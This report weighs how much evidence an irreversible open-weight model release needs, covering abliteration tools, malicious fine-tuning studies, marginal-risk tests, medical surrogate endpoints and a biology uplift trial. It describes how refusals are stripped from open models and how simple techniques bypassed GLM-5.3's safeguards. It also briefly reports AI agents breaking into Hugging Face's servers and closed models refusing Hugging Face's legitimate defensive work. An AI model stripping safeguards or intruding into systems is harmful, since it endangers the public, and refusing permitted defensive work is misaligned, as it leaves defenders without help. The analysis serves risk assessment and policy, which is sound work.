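# How much evidence an irreversible AI release needs when its long-run effects are uncertain

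## Which AI deployments cannot be undone, and what counts as short-horizon evidence?

A company can release a large AI model in two broad ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to a request. A model released the second way has *open weights*. Anyone can download and modify the weights, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model without the company's help or knowledge.

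People often call models with published weights "open source", usually wrongly. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts. The distinction matters little here because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

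Developers cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but they have good reasons to publish them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people who could never pay that much study the model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on their own machines so that sensitive records stay on site.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer who keeps a model's weights closed can still release them later, but cannot take them back once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open weights itself, so the claim does not come from opponents of open release.

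Releasing a model's weights is final because people can keep copies. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, limit their requests, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes them as "lost permanently". Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but it does not remove copies on private disks or other sites. A national ban does not reach copies abroad either, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

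Open weights are as hard to correct as they are to recall. Their developer can release a fixed version but can't make people install it, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

Whoever holds a copy of the model can also disable its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen a model's answers, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a user of open weights can trivially disable them. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Research cited in Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Abliteration finds that direction and edits the weights to suppress it, which stops the model from refusing and leaves its other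 abilities largely intact.

Removing an open model's guardrails no longer takes an expert. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a May 2026 test in which the *Financial Times* used Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration, to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. The altered model answered weapons questions that the original had refused. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said that, by his own figures, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models and had downloaded them 13 million times. Google replied that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its models before launch.

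Hugging Face's listings support the same conclusion. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the site listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. By October, a search for the word returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These counts don't measure harmful use, however, and several listings can derive from one original. Security researchers and police forces also have legitimate uses for models that never refuse.

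Researchers have had little success so far in building refusals that survive tampering. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that further training on fewer than 100 examples could undo them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering is ten times as effective as defences added after training. But Tse and colleagues warn that a user can supply the missing information while the model runs.

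The press test showed that the altered model would answer, but it did not establish that the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. The largest open models need substantial computing power, which keeps some people from running or retraining them. But one well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

### Ranking deployments by what it takes to undo them

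An *irreversible release* is a deployment whose effects the developer cannot undo, or could undo only with prohibitive difficulty. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, which falls near the open end of the range described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Drawing on five years of releases, the paper lists six levels from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through an application, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for their developers to control.

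Sorting the gradient by reversibility instead shows one sharp break, between offering a model through a programming interface and letting people download it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical boundary in the same place. Staged release can fall on either side, depending on what each stage hands over. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019. At each stage, OpenAI could not recall the sizes it had published and controlled only the larger ones it had not yet released.

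Solaiman's levels describe who can access a model but not how much people rely on it. The ranking needs to include reliance separately.

| Deployment | What undoing it takes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal trial | The developer stops the trial | Any damage the system did outside the test |
| Access through the company's servers | The developer switches off access | Answers that users saved, and harm already done with them |
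| Integration into institutions | Each institution finds a substitute and rebuilds its procedures | Lost skills, abandoned older systems |
| Published weights | Every holder of a copy deletes it | Copies and altered versions, indefinitely |

The second row was tested recently. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have achieved the same result for a model whose weights were already public.

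A hosted release is reversible only while the weights remain private. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage. Vetting the people who may download a model is also unreliable, because the developer cannot see whether they pass the files on.

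The third and fourth rows involve different kinds of irreversibility. Publishing weights is technically irreversible because copies exist beyond the developer's reach. Institutional integration is socially irreversible because people and organisations cannot switch back, even though someone could still turn the system off. Technical irreversibility hardly matters if nobody uses the published model. If a hospital network schedules surgeries with a hosted model, the model can technically be shut down, but whoever does so has to answer for the cancelled surgeries. The ranking puts published weights last because no amount of money can recover the copies, whereas an institution can usually leave a system given enough time and money. Social irreversibility may still do more damage in a particular case.

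The two also reinforce each other. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models and will build on open ones instead. AISI counts protection from a supplier withdrawing the product among the benefits of open weights for such users. But a flaw in one popular open model also passes into everything people have built on it.

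### Sorting evidence by when someone could check it

At release, a developer may have test scores, a few studies and some opinions about the future. The relevant feature of each piece of evidence here is how long it would take to find out whether its claim is true.

Capability tests give the quickest results. They measure what a model can do now, such as whether it can find a flaw in software. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open weights, calls such testing an imperfect but essential proxy for real-world capability in dangerous domains. Controlled trials, in which researchers compare participants who are given the model with participants who are not, take weeks or months. Incident records cover harm that has already happened. For open weights, these records are bound to be incomplete because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. Bengio and colleagues find that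 systematic data on harms from AI in general also remain limited for most risks.

Some forecasts count as short-horizon evidence and others do not. A prediction that criminals will use a given model in a major fraud within 12 months can be checked next year. But someone who must decide now cannot wait to see whether a prediction about the balance between attackers and defenders in 2040 is correct. The same problem can arise over a few years. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress by 2030 could plateau, slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically, and a developer deciding in 2026 has to act before learning which.

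*Short-horizon evidence* means test results, trials, incident records and forecasts about outcomes that someone can check within about a year. A *long-horizon outcome* is an effect of a release that appears, or can be measured, only years later. The classification depends on when the outcome can be checked, not on when the evidence was produced, so a forecast for 2050 written this morning is long-horizon evidence. A test score cited in an argument about 2050 is still short-horizon evidence, but the inference from the score to 2050 needs its own justification.

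### What an evidence standard settles

An *evidence standard* is a rule for what evidence counts, how strong it must be, and who must supply it before a decision is made. The first part, admissibility, covers questions such as whether a forecast for 2040 may be considered at all. The second part is strength, for example whether tests must rule out a dangerous capability or need only have failed to find one.

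The third part, the burden of proof, can by itself decide whether a model is released. When tests are inconclusive, the weights stay private if the developer must show that release is acceptably safe, but are released if a regulator must show that release is dangerous. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues for requiring developers to reduce the risks of their models, including open-weight ones, to acceptable levels, but opposes any ban on open models. Thinking Machines Lab proposes to widen access only when the evidence supports it, and acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step.

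Whether a demanding standard of evidence is cautious depends on who has to meet it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used the language of evidence to delay action. That warning is about proof demanded of regulators, whereas an equally strict standard for a developer who wants to publish would hold releases back.

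Policymakers face a version of this problem across AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier statement of the dilemma, in which waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". One common answer is adaptive governance, which *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes as institutions acting on the best available evidence, stating their uncertainties, monitoring what happens and revising their controls. This is sensible for a hosted system, but revising controls is mostly impossible once weights are published, because a new policy can govern the next model but cannot retrieve the one already released. A developer that withholds the weights can still change that decision later.

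### Two meanings of "only short-horizon evidence"

Nobody can observe the long-run effects of a release before making it. Solaiman calls waiting for long-term evidence of consequences "infeasible" for high-risk and powerful systems. A decision-maker's beliefs about those effects at the time of release are therefore forecasts, and a rule that admits only short-horizon evidence is in practice a rule about forecasts.

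It could be either of two rules. Under the strict one, long-run forecasts get no weight. Under the milder one they get less weight than tests, because they are less reliable. A small formula makes the difference plain. Let *S* be the net benefit of a release as far as short-horizon evidence can establish it, *L* the net benefit that a forecast assigns to later years, and *w* a number between 0 and 1 for how far the forecast deserves trust. The developer releases if

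*S* + *wL* > 0.

Take invented figures: *S* is 2, and *L* is −50 because the forecast foresees serious harm. The strict rule sets *w* at 0 and the developer publishes. It would do so if *L* were −50,000. With *w* at 0.1 the sum is −3 and the developer holds back, and the decision flips where *w* equals 0.04. Under the milder rule, then, even a forecast that deserves very little trust can decide the matter if the stakes are high enough, which is exactly what worries people who distrust such forecasts. (The weight *w* expresses doubt about the forecast. It does not mean that harm in 2040 matters less than harm today.)

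The strict rule does not consistently favour one side, because it excludes predicted benefits as well as predicted harms. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that open models broaden defensive capability. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely", CBS News reports. The strict rule disregards whatever either side predicts about the years ahead. Applying the milder rule requires checking how often forecasts of that kind have come true.

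## What evidence do developers rely on when they release model weights?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have both explained at some length why they published a model's weights. Each measured what its model could do, compared the results with models that people could already use, and published because the difference looked small. They were estimating *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Neither developer based its decision on a forecast for later years.

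### Inkling: a comparison with models already public

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, its first model, on July 15, 2026. Mira Murati, who heads the company, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the largest version of GPT-2. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), she may now decide case by case which models to open.

Thinking Machines Lab asked mainly whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose, because Inkling is not one of the most capable models. The lab's internal tests covered offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. Other tests used direct requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Inkling's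 results were similar to those of other open models.

Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained Inkling further, a process called fine-tuning, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. It concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open models.

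Outsiders can check little of this from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which accompanied the weights. The card gives scores for how well the model resists harmful prompts. On the FORTRESS benchmark, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts, against 36.0% for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5. For weapons and hacking, the card gives only the conclusion, without scores or test dates. The programmer Simon Willison (2026, *Inkling*) found the card much shorter than he expects from American laboratories. The company published a fuller explanation on July 31, 16 days after the model became available for anyone to download.

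A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on July 30, after the company had finished testing it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the earlier conclusion almost word for word. But the two models differ in how much hardware they need, which matters for misuse. Inkling-Small scores 40 on a general index of ability, against 41 for Inkling, but its compressed version needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory where Inkling's needs 600. A comparison of abilities alone would find that the second release added nothing, even though it made those abilities available to people with much less hardware. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered accessibility and ease of customisation, but the card does not estimate the effect of accessibility.

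### gpt-oss: making the model as dangerous as possible

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail. It covers gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In earlier assessments, developers had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can remove the refusals. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

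The researchers assumed an attacker would have technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts until it refused almost none of them. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology training used expert-written questions, laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find, and a web browser. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

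The researchers compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, which OpenAI hosted. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

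The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Extra training barely improved its hacking ability. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless given hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

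OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned their own model for harm but not its open rivals, so they probably overstated how much harmful capability gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. Other limits of the tests tend to understate that capability. The tools they attached to the model were simple, their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown flaws, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. A later attacker could attach better tools to the same weights.

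The baseline also changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis had finished, so that part of the study compares gpt-oss with an outdated set of open models.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: scores first, scrutiny later

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026 (The Wire China, 2026). That month, American and British government institutes jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, treats this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed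 the threat. The article doesn't specify whether the test came before the weights were public, so it is unclear whether the result could have informed the release.

The next major Chinese release, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, weakened that reassurance. Z.ai launched it in August as a hosted model and planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners examined it in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise. But Z.ai acknowledged in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

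The card reports these scores in detail but contains no findings from the security partners. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still delayed.

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

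Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to the 56 of 410 by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders. Z.ai's 54.4% is much higher because its score gives credit for partial progress. In another test, Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known flaws, one in the Chrome browser. The model combined them into an attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

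Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed the model, and on September 17 ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Both assessments appeared more than a month after launch. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 sooner, 22 days after the weights came out (CAISI, 2026), but that was still too late to affect the release. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

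### What the marginal-risk test asks

Sayash Kapoor and co-authors set out the marginal-risk test for open models in a 2024 paper, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took it up in a report on open weights the same year. The test compares two futures, one in which the developer publishes and one in which it does not. If *R*₁ is the expected harm with the release and *R*₀ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is

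*R*₁ − *R*₀.

The test is useful because it measures what the decision to release changes. If three public models already give the same accurate answers about a dangerous pathogen as a new model, keeping the new one private protects hardly anyone. An assessment of the model's total ability alone would attribute to the release harm that would have happened anyway. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights.

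The answer still depends on what the developer chooses as *R*₀. Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores give three quite different pictures of GLM-5.3:

| Compared with | Its score | Difference for GLM-5.3 (54.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open weights, June 2026 | 24.4% | 30.0 points higher |
| Kimi K3, open weights, July 2026 | 32.2% | 22.2 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hosted by OpenAI | 76.5% | 22.1 points lower |

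For assessing misuse, the better comparison for GLM-5.3 is with models that run without an operator watching over them, because OpenAI can monitor users of GPT-5.6 Sol and cut them off. GLM-5.3 looks like a large step by that comparison, even if it added no new ability when every existing model is counted. A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that an attacker could get harmful help from it. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals in their biology tests as an upper bound on what an attacker might extract from the hosted model.

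### Small steps from a rising baseline

If a test allows each new release to raise the existing risk by up to 5%, fifteen releases can more than double the risk even though every developer passes. The first release can raise it from 1 to 1.05, the second starts from 1.05, and after the fifteenth it can reach 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.08. A stricter limit of 2% delays the doubling until about the 35th release but doesn't prevent it.

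Fifteen releases is a plausible number, since the two Inkling model cards alone list nine open models from other developers. But most of these probably added little, because a model weaker than one already available does not raise the risk by another 5%. The arithmetic applies to releases of models that are each slightly more capable than those already available, or that make existing abilities easier to use.

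Small increases in risk from one model to the next are also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some tests, especially in hacking, which made it difficult to tell whether two models were equally capable. Test scores and risk are different quantities, so a 5% rise in risk need not appear as five points on a test. But if the tests cannot distinguish one model from the next, risk could rise steadily even if each comparison finds "no material difference".

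OpenAI's researchers raised this objection to their own method. They warned that a series of open releases could carry the frontier to High or even Critical capability without any single large jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer following that advice would release a model only if it passed both a comparison with its predecessors and a fixed limit on risk. The fixed limit keeps small increases from adding up indefinitely, but a developer may have to withhold a model when a similar one is already public, a drawback the marginal test avoids. The effect of withholding it then depends on what other developers do.

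Thinking Machines Lab accepts part of the objection. It calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and wants developers to also ask whether defences in the wider world are ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal by a group of scholars, goes further and would base a model's degree of openness on demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, explicitly not on precedent. Under that rule, the existence of a dangerous open model would not by itself justify releasing another.

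Another problem is who sets the baseline. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises assessments that rest on "a moving target" and a company's internal framework, with no outside oversight. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models still became part of the baseline for the next developer, whose assessment, however careful, can therefore start from a level of risk that nobody assessed.

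### The July 2026 letter and the replies

The companies that signed the July letter for open weights acknowledged that such models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face needed such models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Closed models misclassified its efforts to reverse-engineer the attack as an attempted exploit and refused to help, so it used open models instead.

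Anthropic instead gave defenders access first. Through Project Glasswing, trusted organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This shows that defenders can benefit from a powerful model without anyone publishing its weights. But Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender without the right access can be shut out when it most needs help. Neither case shows whether attackers or defenders gain more once everyone has the model.

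Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes Anthropic as supporting open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but adds that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, Anthropic's condition would exclude the leading open models. The same essay lists OpenAI among the letter's signatories, but on August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

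Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also objects to a ban, but because most of the capable open models are Chinese and an American ban would leave the world relying on them. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. His plan depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and researchers have had little success building them.

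The Astral Codex Ten essay takes a third position, which relies most on incident records. It predicts that open weights will prove unsustainable but favors waiting for a first, limited disaster before acting. It argues that governments resist preparing for threats but react strongly once harm occurs, and that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. An early attack with few deaths would then trigger a ban in time to prevent far deadlier ones. The essay acknowledges that the main weakness of this argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. Another weakness is that a ban would come too late for the model used in the attack, because its release could not be reversed.

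### Which later effects the assessments considered

OpenAI's researchers considered what might happen after the release of gpt-oss. They warned about a series of small steps and thought that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They offered both concerns as guidance for future releases, without giving a date or probability for either. They based their finding about gpt-oss itself on test scores from 2025.

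Thinking Machines Lab says that open models have the long-run benefit of keeping expertise from concentrating in a few companies, and that the long-run balance between attackers and defenders is uncertain. It measured neither for Inkling, and its conclusion concerns the open models that existed in July 2026. The company has since offered researchers credits worth up to $50,000 each to study the safety of open models, including ways to speed up defensive abilities more than offensive ones (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*).

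Z.ai's model card contains no estimate of later effects, and the joint government test of Kimi K3 measured what that model could do in July. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it did forecast that the ability to build complete exploits would spread to many other models, and by September it had found that ability in GLM-5.3. This is also short-horizon evidence, because the forecast took five months to check.

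## What can a short test show about long-run harm?

A developer who tests a model before release wants to know how much harm it will cause, but the test measures something else, such as how many virology questions the model answers correctly. The score is a *surrogate measure*, used in place of an outcome that cannot yet be measured. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades because it can take years to learn whether a drug keeps patients alive, and some of those surrogates have been very poor predictors of survival.

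### What a surrogate has to do

A surrogate must do more than correlate with the outcome. As Fleming and DeMets wrote in their 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome. This requires that the treatment's whole effect run through the surrogate and that the link between the surrogate and the outcome stay stable. Prentice gave the standard formal criterion in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which is that patients with the same surrogate reading must have the same prospects whether or not they took the drug.

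The best-known failure involves heart drugs. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, so doctors expected suppressing the irregular beats to save lives. Three drugs suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved all three for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they reduced deaths.

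The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also prevent deaths. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, and gave each patient either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to Journal Watch. The drugs improved the surrogate, the count of irregular beats, but more than doubled the death rate through some effect that the count did not capture. Fleming and DeMets regard such unintended effects as the most important reason that surrogates fail.

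Release assessments usually depend on the reverse inference, that a release adds no harm if the test shows no added capability. Prentice's criterion would justify this inference because, according to *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, it guarantees that any effect on the outcome also appears in the surrogate. But the criterion can fail to hold here too. In a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming described a trial of gamma-interferon in children with an immune disorder. Researchers had considered judging the drug by whether it helped the children's cells kill bacteria. The drug had no measurable effect on bacterial killing but cut serious infections by 70%, so a trial that measured only the surrogate would have missed the benefit.

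A short-term measure that predicts long-run outcomes for one treatment may not predict them for another. Statins lowered both cholesterol and deaths, so improved cholesterol seemed to be a reliable sign that a drug would save lives. Torcetrapib, which may work differently, also improved cholesterol readings, but investigators stopped its trial early because more patients were dying on the drug than in the control group. Similarly, a benchmark that predicted the misuse of chatbots could fail to predict the misuse of models that work unsupervised for hours.

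### Combining several early measures

One surrogate can miss part of an effect that several would catch together. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for combining them. It needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment and how the early measures changed. The second is a set of older records that contain the same early measures and the long-run outcome. The older records supply a prediction for each combination of early results:

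index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

where *Y* is the long-run outcome, *S* the early measures and *X* background facts such as age. The estimated long-run effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher. We can therefore predict, years before the pupils graduate, that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

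Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and predicted them from early results there and records from three other sites. The prediction based on six quarters of data came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years.

The method depends on three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be alike apart from the treatment, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must capture the whole effect, as Prentice required. And the relation between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the older records. Clickbait breaks the last assumption. If the older records cover honest advertisements, clicks predict sales, but a misleading advertisement can raise clicks without selling anything.

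Researchers cannot test the assumptions with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues could check theirs only because the nine-year results already existed. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-run results across several studies. A library for open-weight models would need comparable test scores for many past releases, along with measurements of the harm each had caused years later. The most capable open models are only months old, and their developers cannot see what people do with the copies.

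Publishing weights is permanent, which creates a further difficulty for short tests. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the experiment ends, so early measures cannot have captured its whole effect. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which summarises the conclusions of a workshop on this problem attended by 26 experts from online platforms and universities.

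### How far a clean record lowers the risk

Even a test that measured harm directly would leave a good deal of risk open. Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no harm. If each run is independent and causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

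*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%. If users later made ten million similar requests, that rate would mean 100,000 harmful results. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need three million clean runs.

This formula assumes that runs are independent, which is not fully true in many tests. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and a model that passes a task once nearly always passes it again, the tester learns little more than from running each task once. The bound is then closer to 10%.

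For dangers that unfold over time, the length of the test limits what anyone can learn, however many runs it includes. Suppose a release either carries no hazard or carries a 5% chance per year of a serious harm, and that the two possibilities look equally likely. If the hazard is real, the chance of three months without harm is 0.95 to the power of one quarter, or about 98.7%. If there is no hazard, it is 100%. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hazard after a clean quarter:

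(0.5 × 0.987) / (0.5 × 0.987 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497.

The clean quarter lowered the probability from 50% to 49.7%. A clean year would lower it to 48.7%, and ten clean years to about 37%. Reaching 5% would take 57 clean years.

The result is very different for a hazard that causes harm quickly. The table starts from the same 50% and varies the chance that a real hazard would cause visible harm within three months.

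| Chance of visible harm within three months, if the hazard is real | Probability of the hazard after three clean months |
|---|---|
| 0% (the effects begin later) | 50% |
| 1.3% (the 5%-a-year hazard) | 49.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The best short test of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology is a laboratory study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model reverse genetics, which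 is how a virus is made from its known genetic sequence.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

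Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a more than twofold gain. AI users also tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it.

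The trial had less statistical power than planned. Its design assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that AI made no difference. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it makes a fivefold or tenfold advantage on a typical task unlikely for those models and users.

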